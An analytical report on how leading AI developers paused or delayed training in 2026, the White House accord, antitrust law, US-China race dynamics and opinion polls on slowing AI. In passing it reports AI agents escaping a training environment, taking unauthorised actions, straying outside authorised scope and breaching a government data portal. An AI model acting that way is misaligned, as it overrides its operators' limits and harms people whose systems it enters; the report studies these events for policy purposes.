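OpenAI paused first. According to its post *Path to Astra* (September 2026), for two weeks in August it stopped the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic was the second leading developer to reveal a pause, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. It had stopped some training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, including one in which its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions.

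In September, another OpenAI agent escaped from the closed environment where the company was training it. OpenAI then paused training and testing of its most capable models. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the pause came "at a real competitive cost", but it is unclear how long it lasted. Later that month, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests. That decision is weak evidence of restraint, because OpenAI also had a commercial reason not to release a model that ignores its instructions.

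Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had delayed a model called Muse over safety and security concerns, but implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026).

The longest delay came before any of this. Amodei said in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model for safety reasons for four months, from February to June (Constantin 2026, *I take responsibility*). He thought Anthropic had probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result. Unlike a pause in development, holding back a release lets a company keep using the model for its own research, so it may keep more of its technical lead than of its commercial one.

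### Amodei's three steps and the White House Accord

Amodei published his call to slow down on 12 September. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for developers to learn much from them about how dangerous AI might behave. Developers can learn far more from today's models about what can go wrong, and he believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

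He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. In the first, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. In the third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, whatever its rivals did. That step would help companies check any later promise to slow down, though it doesn't slow anyone down by itself.

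Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and pledged that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (September 2026). Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, posted "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already supported having the ability to slow down, as his colleague Stephanie Chan noted when she signed the staff statement. Altman's pledge came closest in this period to one company matching another's commitment, but it covered inspection rather than the pace of development.

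On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Each measure concerns oversight, so a company could follow all of them while developing AI as fast as it could.

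### The announcements of 30 November

Anthropic then slowed down again without a new incident. In his second essay, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns by predicting huge amounts of text. He said Anthropic wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. If he was not satisfied by January, the delay would continue.

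Anthropic also postponed some launches until it could prevent misuse more reliably, and moved more than 100 additional technical employees to safety-related work, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*.

A third measure is aimed at recursive self-improvement. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment and wants Congress to require a longer wait from every frontier developer. At today's pace the rule should slow Anthropic only slightly, because its researchers can keep using the previous model and lose only two weeks of the new one's advantage. The rule would slow Anthropic much more if each model could design the next within days, because the wait would limit a chain of models to about 26 generations a year.

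A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence can exceed human abilities. Companies could raise the limits as safety methods improved, but would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control.

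OpenAI wants to define these limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. A model that always gives the correct next word a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4. Pachocki had proposed the measure on 22 November. He thought AI might fundamentally improve its own training methods as early as 2027, according to cash.ch's *OpenAI-Chefwissenschaftler schlägt gemeinsame Grenzen für KI vor*. He wanted developers to promise not to cross a shared limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

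A limit on perplexity alone would be easy to get around. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that perplexity measures only pretraining, and that scores are hard to compare between companies that divide text into pieces differently. On OpenAI's chart, GPT-5.2 scores little better than GPT-4, which is almost three years older. Nearly all the company's progress in those years came from later stages of training. A developer could therefore stay within the limit and still make its models much more capable, which is presumably why OpenAI would combine perplexity with other tests.

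Publishing the scores was still a concession, because it told competitors how far OpenAI had got. But outsiders can't verify the scores because they come from OpenAI's internal code, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Altman and Brockman also did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The main difference between the two plans is that OpenAI wants companies to agree on limits, while Amodei wants a law.

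### What the companies kept doing

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. On 19 November it listed its shares on Nasdaq, raising $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. Its prospectus suggests that it did not plan to slow down. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the core business plan is recursive self-improvement, and that Anthropic warns it will lose to its rivals without this. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that Anthropic wanted investors to pay for a race towards greater AI autonomy, even though it admitted that safety might not keep up.

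Google does not appear to have announced a pause. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Google says the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents. Logan Kilpatrick of Google had said in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement". Google was releasing these models in the same month that Anthropic put off its training run.

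| Company and time | What it held back | How long | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, from February | Release of Mythos | Four months | Safety |
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning for its latest models | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Safety and security after the Hugging Face attack |
| Anthropic, summer | Some training of unreleased models | Several weeks | Two incidents with its own models |
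| Meta, by September | Release of Muse | Unclear | Safety and security |
| OpenAI, September | Training and testing of its most capable models | Unclear | An agent's escape |
| OpenAI, October | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved | Poor results in safety tests |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | A higher standard of security and alignment |
| Google | No announced pause | – | – |

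### How much the pauses cost

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest American rival, a six-week delay would use up almost half of that lead. But in September he wanted a year or two for safety work, and six weeks is only about a ninth of one year.

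The delay also slows Anthropic's progress by six weeks only if pretraining was limiting it. A commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would use the time and chips for later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would expose a deception on that scale. Tech Trenches similarly complains that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day training begins.

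The one piece of evidence that the delay is real is that Anthropic had already disclosed it, as a pause of more than a month, in the prospectus it filed on 26 October. Companies can face legal penalties for false statements to investors, so even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic moved something. But the prospectus said the purpose was to protect model weights from theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026), and even a company that cared only about winning would want to keep its weights away from rivals. Amodei's essay gives a second main purpose, improving alignment before training begins, which would be better evidence of restraint.

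Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. The index provider MSCI was adding the company to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy the shares, so the rise is not good evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

### Protecting the leaders from competition

Many critics suspect that the leading AI companies want rules in order to keep competitors out. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted this accusation in June, when Amodei called for mandatory testing. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, made it in November. He argued that regulation lets companies that can afford many lawyers write the rules and shut out others. He also objected that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but doesn't discuss how to align the officials who would be able to shut it down.

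The fixed cost of complying with rules does favour large companies. If tests and evaluators cost $50 million a year, they would take up a quarter of a small developer's $200 million budget, but only about 0.3% of the $16.8 billion in revenue that Anthropic made in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Amodei's rules would apply only to developers at or near the frontier, so a company like Le Pogam's would be exempt unless it started building frontier models, but a small developer trying to catch up would have to comply.

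Whether a slowdown protects the leading companies depends on its design. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader waits at the safety line while the follower goes at full speed until it catches up. A limit based on an AI system's capabilities would work like this and would disadvantage the leader most. But if every developer had to slow down by the same proportion, the current ranking would be much harder to change. A company that wants protection could easily propose the wrong design in the name of safety.

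A draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional staff, reported by Politico in October, gives some reason to read the companies' proposals closely. According to Tech Trenches, the draft would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It would also have overridden some state laws on AI safety. Six weeks after Politico's report, Amodei wrote in an essay that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and Mowshowitz strongly agreed. Tech Trenches considers the draft a better guide than the essay to what Anthropic wants. But two days after the report, an Anthropic policy lead had said the company would change the wording on state laws, so criticism of the draft may have changed the company's position.

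Self-interest does not make a proposal wrong. Anthropic would gain if its rivals had to slow down, and the public might gain too.

### Antitrust law

Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually treat agreements between competitors to limit output as illegal without weighing their benefits. A pact to delay new AI models could closely resemble such an agreement.

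Concern for safety might not be a sufficient defence. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous work, but the Court held that competitors can't defend an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful. There is good reason to be suspicious of such agreements, because a coordinated slowdown can harm the public. In 1969, the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing devices to reduce exhaust pollution.

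Both the government and customers can sue, and customers can claim three times their losses. Subscribers might sue if they believed a pact had kept a better model off the market, even if officials had informally welcomed the pact. Companies would probably need Congress to pass an exemption to protect them from such suits.

The law allows a company to pause on its own, even if it has noticed that its rivals are pausing, and allows companies to ask Congress together for rules that would bind them all. Companies also have more freedom to agree on safety standards than on speed, because courts usually weigh a standard's benefits against any harm to competition. But a chief executive who publicly offers to slow down if a named rival does the same could attract regulators' attention. Companies that want to slow down therefore have a legal reason to appear to have decided alone, which makes it harder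 for others to tell whether they have an understanding.

### Whether slowing down goes far enough

Other critics thought the companies were doing far too little. A coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, declared that Anthropic was not a safe developer, and more than a hundred people protested outside the company's offices. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, had written in his comment on the staff statement that the world was in a "deadly race" and had to coordinate to survive. People who think nobody knows how to control superintelligence value a delay of weeks mainly as practice for a longer one.

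Amodei replies that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. He thinks that AI will bring great benefits and that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He also thinks that people can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to doubt this.

Roger Dearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, defends this position with rough numbers. Suppose AI turns out well 80% of the time if Anthropic develops it quickly, but only 60% if a rival does. If Anthropic stopped, the chance of a good outcome would fall, even though continuing carries a 20% risk of disaster. On this view, it makes sense for a company to ask for a slowdown that covers everyone and to refuse to stop alone.

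The weak point of the calculation is the gap between the two percentages, because every developer can believe that it is the careful one, and they can't all be right. The calculation also treats the rival's behaviour as fixed, as the example in *The Manhattan Trap* does, and ignores the options between full speed and a complete stop. A company can give up part of its lead without losing the race, and Anthropic apparently decided in November that it could do this.

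### Collective restraint or separate pauses

The best evidence that the companies had no understanding with each other comes from OpenAI. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that on 30 November OpenAI complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. A company that had paused in return for a rival's pause would have needed to know at least that about the rival.

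Most of the training pauses followed a scare at the company that paused. The pauses of August and September came after AI agents had escaped or broken into systems. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in the same month that OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. When Anthropic delayed its next training run in November, Google was releasing new models, and OpenAI responded by proposing limits rather than delaying its own training.

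Dearnaley suggests that the companies might have influenced each other without an agreement. He estimates that OpenAI had lost about six weeks to its safety problems in the autumn, so Anthropic may have felt able to delay for about as long. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model predicts something like this, since a company loses less by being careful when a rival slows down. But a single pair of delays could easily be a coincidence, and Google's behaviour is evidence against this explanation.

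So far, the companies have paused unilaterally and in parallel after a shock. These pauses are still evidence against a strong form of the argument about racing, which holds that no leading company can slow down at all while its competitors carry on. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down for weeks at a time, and Anthropic did so once without a new incident. The pauses don't show whether a company would give up its place at the frontier, which a longer slowdown might require if the others refused to join.

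The companies have also begun to build some of what they would need to slow down together. Outside evaluators have started work at Anthropic, Altman has promised to admit them at OpenAI, and OpenAI has published figures it used to keep secret. In January, Anthropic will have to decide whether to start training its next model. Amodei has said the decision depends on the company's own progress on safety. If it came to depend on whether OpenAI and Google were waiting too, the companies would for the first time be doing what the staff had in mind in their statement.

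## The United States and China: is there a race, and what kind?

American companies that wanted to slow down together would still face the objection that China would use the time to catch up. People who make this objection assume that the Chinese government is racing towards the same goal, and that a Chinese lead would be worse than the risks of hurrying.

### The security dilemma

Two governments can end up in a race that neither wanted. One takes a step to protect itself, the other sees a threat and responds, and the first takes the response as proof that it was right to worry. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, a term John Herz introduced in 1950.

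For example, the United States might build an AI that finds weaknesses in American software so that engineers can fix them. The same AI could find weaknesses in Chinese software. Chinese officials can't see how the Americans use it, so they build one too, and American officials conclude that China is preparing to attack.

This can happen even if both sides reason well. Suppose the United States has the stag hunt payoffs described earlier, so it should hold back only if it thinks the chance that China will hold back is above two thirds. It starts at 70%. Then China builds a huge military data centre. If China planned to race, it would have built one with a probability of 90%, but it might also have built one for defence while planning to hold back, with a probability of 60%. The chance that China will hold back is now

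(0.7 × 0.6) / (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9),

or 61%. The United States starts to race, although China probably meant to hold back.

Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and nobody can tell which one a country is preparing to do. AI may meet both conditions. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who fear that AI could help attackers invent biological weapons, or find the submarines and mobile launchers that a country relies on to strike back after a nuclear attack. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could defeat such methods even if a superintelligence designed them. But fear of losing the ability to strike back might still make a government quicker to attack in a crisis. AI is also harder to count than missiles, and tests of what it can do are imprecise, so both sides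 could go into a war expecting to win.

### What the United States has said and done

In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. President Trump has since described the competition in similar terms. In September 2026 he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". In November, after returning from China, he said "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

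"SI" stands for "super intelligence", which Trump's administration now uses to mean all AI because he dislikes the word "artificial". Researchers use the term for systems far more capable than humans, but his remark could be as much about chatbots, chips and factory robots. It shows that he wants the United States to lead in AI, but not necessarily that the government has decided to build superintelligence.

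American policy on chip exports has also gone back and forth. In October 2022 the Biden administration stopped sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. In 2025 the Trump administration first blocked a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, then allowed it, and in December agreed to sales of the more powerful H200. Rendall and colleagues see this loosening as a sign that the government has not consistently tried to race.

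In November 2026, three days before Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that the H200 remains the best chip China can buy under licence. He said Chinese companies were ordering few H200s because they were trying to build their own chips, although he thought they were probably many years behind.

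Export controls are an example of a security dilemma. American officials see them as a way to keep a dangerous technology from a rival, while Chinese officials can see them as an attempt to keep their country weak. The controls also give China a reason to make its own chips, which would eventually leave the United States with less influence over Chinese AI. Trump acknowledged that China will develop its own chips if the United States refuses to sell any. But selling better chips would help Chinese developers now, and someone who expects superintelligence within three years may not care much about what chip factories China will have in ten years.

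### What China has said and done

China's government itself announced in 2017 that it wanted the country to be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. But its plans have mostly concerned industry. Its "AI Plus" programme, published in August 2025, aims to get factories, hospitals, schools and government offices to use AI.

China has also regulated AI more tightly than the United States in some respects. Since 2023, companies have had to register public chatbots with the authorities and keep them from producing content the state forbids. These rules do more to protect the Communist Party's control over information than to guard against a runaway AI, but they show that the government is willing to slow companies down for its own reasons. In Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to China's state news agency, Xinhua,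 quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

Rendall and colleagues conclude that China isn't obviously trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, "at any rate in public", and note that neither country has imposed the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. Several leading Chinese companies publish their models' weights for anyone to download, which suggests that the models aren't being treated as weapons. But publishing weights also helps a company that is behind win users, and it could stop once it caught up.

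The founder of DeepSeek has said that his company aims to build AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive called superintelligence the ultimate aim. Chinese companies can therefore be racing to superintelligence while their government is mainly interested in economic growth. The government could also change its mind quickly. Official statements can hide a large secret effort, as they did with the Soviet biological weapons programme, although a project that needs enormous data centres would be harder to conceal.

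### Spending and the gap between models

Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* put private investment in AI in 2024 at $109 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China. These figures exaggerate the difference in total spending because they leave out government money and what large technology companies spend on their own data centres.

The gap between the models is much smaller than the gap in investment. In January 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. Amodei gave a similar estimate in November. Both estimates measure the gap in time, and developers may now make more progress in a month than they used to. If American developers have doubled their speed, as METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests, a seven-month lead today covers as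 much progress as a 14-month lead did a year ago.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argues that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. A country too far behind to catch up might prefer an agreement to a race, and a leader with no close rival could be careful without losing its lead.

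The size of the gap also limits what the United States could do alone. Amodei wanted an extra year or two for alignment research. If the United States took that time and Chinese developers kept up their speed, its seven-month lead would be gone before the first year was over. Chinese developers might slow down too, because they learn partly from American models and would have less to copy if those models improved more slowly. How long the lead would last therefore depends heavily on how much of China's progress comes from copying, and outsiders can only guess at that.

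### Talk of a race

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), the Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh argued that describing AI as a race is dangerous even if nobody is racing, because it makes caution look like defeat and makes it harder to discuss risks that countries share. They also warned that if this language leads to a real race, developers may cut corners, and a victory could give too few people too much power.

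ÓhÉigeartaigh went further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They think some people who tell this story believe it and others may be exaggerating on purpose. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which know more about AI than the politicians they advise and gain from favourable policies. Politicians and contractors similarly gained from the missile gap.

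Companies in the industry have different interests, however. AI developers benefit from rules that keep chips away from Chinese competitors, while Nvidia has lobbied to sell chips to them. Self-interest can explain both positions, so it can't show which one is right. Talk of a race could also help cause one, regardless of who started it. A president who says that the winner takes everything gives his rival a reason to try to win, and Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if American officials keep saying that a race is under way.

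People who think the race has real strategic stakes reply that the danger doesn't depend on China's present plans. Amodei wants developers to slow down in a way that preserves the American lead, because he does not want authoritarian states to get powerful AI first. Aschenbrenner feared that a dictatorship with superintelligence could last indefinitely, because it could watch everyone and put down any revolt. Bessent gave a more immediate reason, saying that American companies need their lead to defend against "dangerous" Chinese models that people already use in cyberattacks.

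This reply is strongest as a claim about the future. Politicians who regard superintelligence as science fiction have no reason to race towards it today, but they might change their minds within weeks if a rival's AI began to improve itself rapidly. A government that started preparing only then could be too late. But the same reasoning supports making an agreement before that happens, while neither side thinks it is about to win.

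### Why racing might defeat its own purpose

*The Manhattan Trap*, by Katzke and Futerman, argues that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence are reasons against one. These assumptions are that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states act rationally and care most about survival. Under these assumptions, a race creates three dangers.

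A race to build superintelligence carries three dangers. The first is losing control of the AI. The second is war, since a rival that expected to lose everything might attack before the leader finished. The third is to liberal democracy, because a government with a superintelligence could overpower its own courts, voters and opposition as easily as a foreign state. Americans could therefore lose the freedoms they had hoped to protect even if they won the race. Katzke and Futerman think these dangers are large enough to make the situation a stag hunt. Roussel and colleagues also argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

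*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Rendall and colleagues, gives similar advice. Like *The Manhattan Trap*, it warns of war and loss of control, but its third danger is that the country that starts the race could lose it. Only one country can win, and it may not be the United States. A race would also raise tension over Taiwan, which China claims as its territory and which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

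Rendall and colleagues are less hopeful than Katzke and Futerman about restricting superintelligence. They doubt that governments would accept the monitoring that restrictions would require, and they expect better algorithms to eventually let people build superintelligence with widely available hardware. They think joint safety research might succeed even if restrictions fail, since it would make whoever builds superintelligence first more likely to know how to align it.

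Both arguments depend on what the leaders believe, and a leader may believe their own project is safe. Suppose a government values winning the race at 1, a lasting agreement to hold back at 0.8, and any other result, including an agreement its rival breaks, at 0. The expected value of racing is then the chance of winning, times the chance of avoiding war, times the chance of keeping control of the AI.

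| What the leader believes | Chance of winning | Risk of war | Risk of losing control | Value of racing | How reliable an agreement must be |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own AI may be dangerous | 70% | 10% | 20% | 0.50 | 63% |
| Its own AI is safe | 70% | 10% | 2% | 0.62 | 77% |
| Its own AI is safe and it will win easily | 95% | 2% | 2% | 0.91 | No agreement is good enough |

The numbers are invented, but they show which beliefs determine whether a leader prefers to race. A leader that is confident in its own AI is harder to satisfy, but an agreement is still possible because the leader could lose the race or start a war. A leader that is also sure of an easy win does better by racing, whatever its rival promises, so it has the preferences of a player in the prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman could answer that such a leader is mistaken, since a nuclear-armed rival would not wait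 to be defeated. They may be right, but the leader's choice depends on its own estimate.

Trump may be close to the last row. He told Fox News that the race to superintelligence is winner-takes-all, according to Outlook India's *Trump: 'We Spy On China, They Spy On Us' Before Xi Meeting*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes him calling the technology "almost completely good" with "some bad elements". Someone who thinks the prize is decisive and the danger small accepts the argument for racing but leaves out the danger that would turn it into an argument against racing.

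The danger to democracy may not restrain such a leader either, because whoever would control a superintelligence has the least to fear from it. Evidence of loss of control seems more likely to change a leader's mind, particularly if both governments have seen it. Joint safety research could produce such evidence, and a confident leader can agree to it without stopping AI development. But safety research can also make AI more useful, so each government would worry about helping the other catch up.

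### The dialogue and the incident channel

Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led AI talks between the two governments in September 2026. The talks were part of the countries' trade negotiations, as China's commerce ministry explained in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials had already met about AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden, and that November Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

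Later in September 2026, Xi visited Washington, and each government published its own account of the agreement. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for communicating about "SI incidents". The Chinese text has the same two items but calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said that the leaders had agreed on the new term "Super Intelligence". Neither government promised in these texts to slow down or limit anything, which matters more than the difference in names.

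On 10 November, Bessent said the two sides expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command", as Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

Nine days later, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks mentions this. He also described the agreement's scope inconsistently, as "any military decisions" at one point and a "major military operation" at another. The second description would leave out most strikes by a single drone. Xinhua's account of Xi's remarks refers to human control of AI in general. Because the promise is unwritten and its scope is uncertain, it would be hard for either side to hold the other to it.

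The next round of talks was due by the end of November. The Taiwanese news site UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two sides had confirmed it for 27 November. It is unclear whether they met that day and, if they did, what they agreed.

An incident channel could still ease one part of the security dilemma. If an American AI agent escaped and broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials might take it for a deliberate attack. A quick warning from Washington could stop them from retaliating. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by VOA, expects the channel to cover incidents that do serious harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, points out that both governments would first need to make their own companies report such incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before they notify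 each other.

Each side would also have to believe the other's warnings. "We spy on China, they spy on us," Trump said in Shenzhen. A government caught hacking could blame a runaway AI. A company's logs might show whether the excuse was true, but they might also reveal how its systems work. Triolo thinks the channel's survival depends on how well the two sides protect such information.

The talks are also vulnerable because they are tied to trade. In 2024 China suspended talks on nuclear arms control because the United States had sold weapons to Taiwan, and a tariff dispute could interrupt the AI talks in the same way. McGuire thinks the September summit may already have achieved close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. Cui Fan, a Chinese economist quoted by Global Times, believes the United States wants to manage risks together while keeping its lead. This may work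 for warnings about accidents, which require the United States to give up nothing, but an agreement on the pace of AI development would have to settle what happens to that lead.

### Other states

Several other countries control things that both rivals need. Taiwan manufactures most of the best AI chips, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print them. South Korea makes much of the memory that AI chips use. American export controls would work badly without these countries' cooperation, and so would any agreement to limit computing power. Countries that host data centres can decide whether to rent computing power to Chinese companies, although new American rules restrict this.

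Countries outside the race share its risks. Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal, but Australia has no part in the channel between Washington and Beijing. A group of such countries could demand the same warnings, and could make them a condition for selling chips or machines to either side. They may struggle to get the United States to join anything larger, since Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation", as he told the other Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. China proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI in July 2025, but countries that fear Chinese influence may not want Beijing to lead it.

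## Surveys on slowing down

Official statements are a poor guide to which game the United States and China think they are in. Surveying people on whether they would want their side to hold back if the other side did too, and whether they would want it to hold back even if the other side raced, could be a better one. The combinations of answers correspond to the games described earlier.

| If the rival holds back | If the rival races | Matching game |
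|---|---|---|
| Hold back | Race | Stag hunt |
| Race | Race | Prisoner's dilemma, or Deadlock |
| Race | Hold back | Chicken |
| Hold back | Hold back | None of these, because caution is best either way |

Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* is a parody in which a supporter keeps proposing that America and China both pause, and an opponent keeps replying that America can't pause alone. Pollsters have asked Americans about a pause in many forms, but the polls below are mostly about America pausing alone, and none includes a question about both countries pausing.

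### American opinion after the summer of 2026

The AP-NORC Center, which the Associated Press runs with a research organisation at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 American adults from 24 to 28 September 2026. OpenAI's pause in training its most capable models was in the news that week. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States and 8% thought too slowly. Among Democrats, 76% thought it was developing too quickly, compared with 54% of Republicans. The center recruits its panel by random sampling, so its figures deserve more trust than those from panels people sign up for.

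That same week, Quinnipiac University asked what American AI companies should do. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reports that 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Another 14% preferred the current pace and 5% a faster one, according to El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*. The poll surveyed 1,202 adults, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI's Potential Threat to Humanity*.

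CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* describes a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September. Very few people wanted to stop AI completely, and the general view was that it should slow down. Quinnipiac's option to stop was more popular, probably because that stop would end once somebody had checked the systems.

The July attack on Hugging Face does not seem to have created this majority. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53% expected AI to do them more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) gives the figure for April 2025 as 44%, so most of the increase came before the attack. In an earlier Fox News poll, covered in the outlet's article *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, 6 in 10 registered voters already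 said that the use of AI was moving too quickly.

Voters who want slower AI development have no obvious party to vote for. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. President Trump opposes slowing down, and 67% disapproved of how he was handling AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

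### If China does not slow down

Most Americans still choose safety when a pollster mentions that China might benefit. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that a majority of the 2,702 registered voters surveyed by Change Research in April 2026 preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that 8 in 10 voters in a Fox News poll chose a careful approach that managed the risks over rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. In 2025, only 9% of Americans told Gallup that the government should develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules on safety and data security.

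Taken literally, these answers mean that most voters have neither prisoner's dilemma nor stag hunt preferences, because in both games a player races if its rival does. The remaining possibilities are the game of chicken and a preference for caution whatever China does.

Some evidence suggests that Americans' preferences fit a game of chicken. When Change Research polled 2,299 voters in March 2025, a majority wanted to keep America's lead and to slow down China's AI. Most people in the CBS survey thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. These people might most prefer that only China hold back, but still think that both countries racing would be the worst outcome. However, wanting to lead is not the same as wanting to race, because a country can stay ahead of a slow rival without hurrying.

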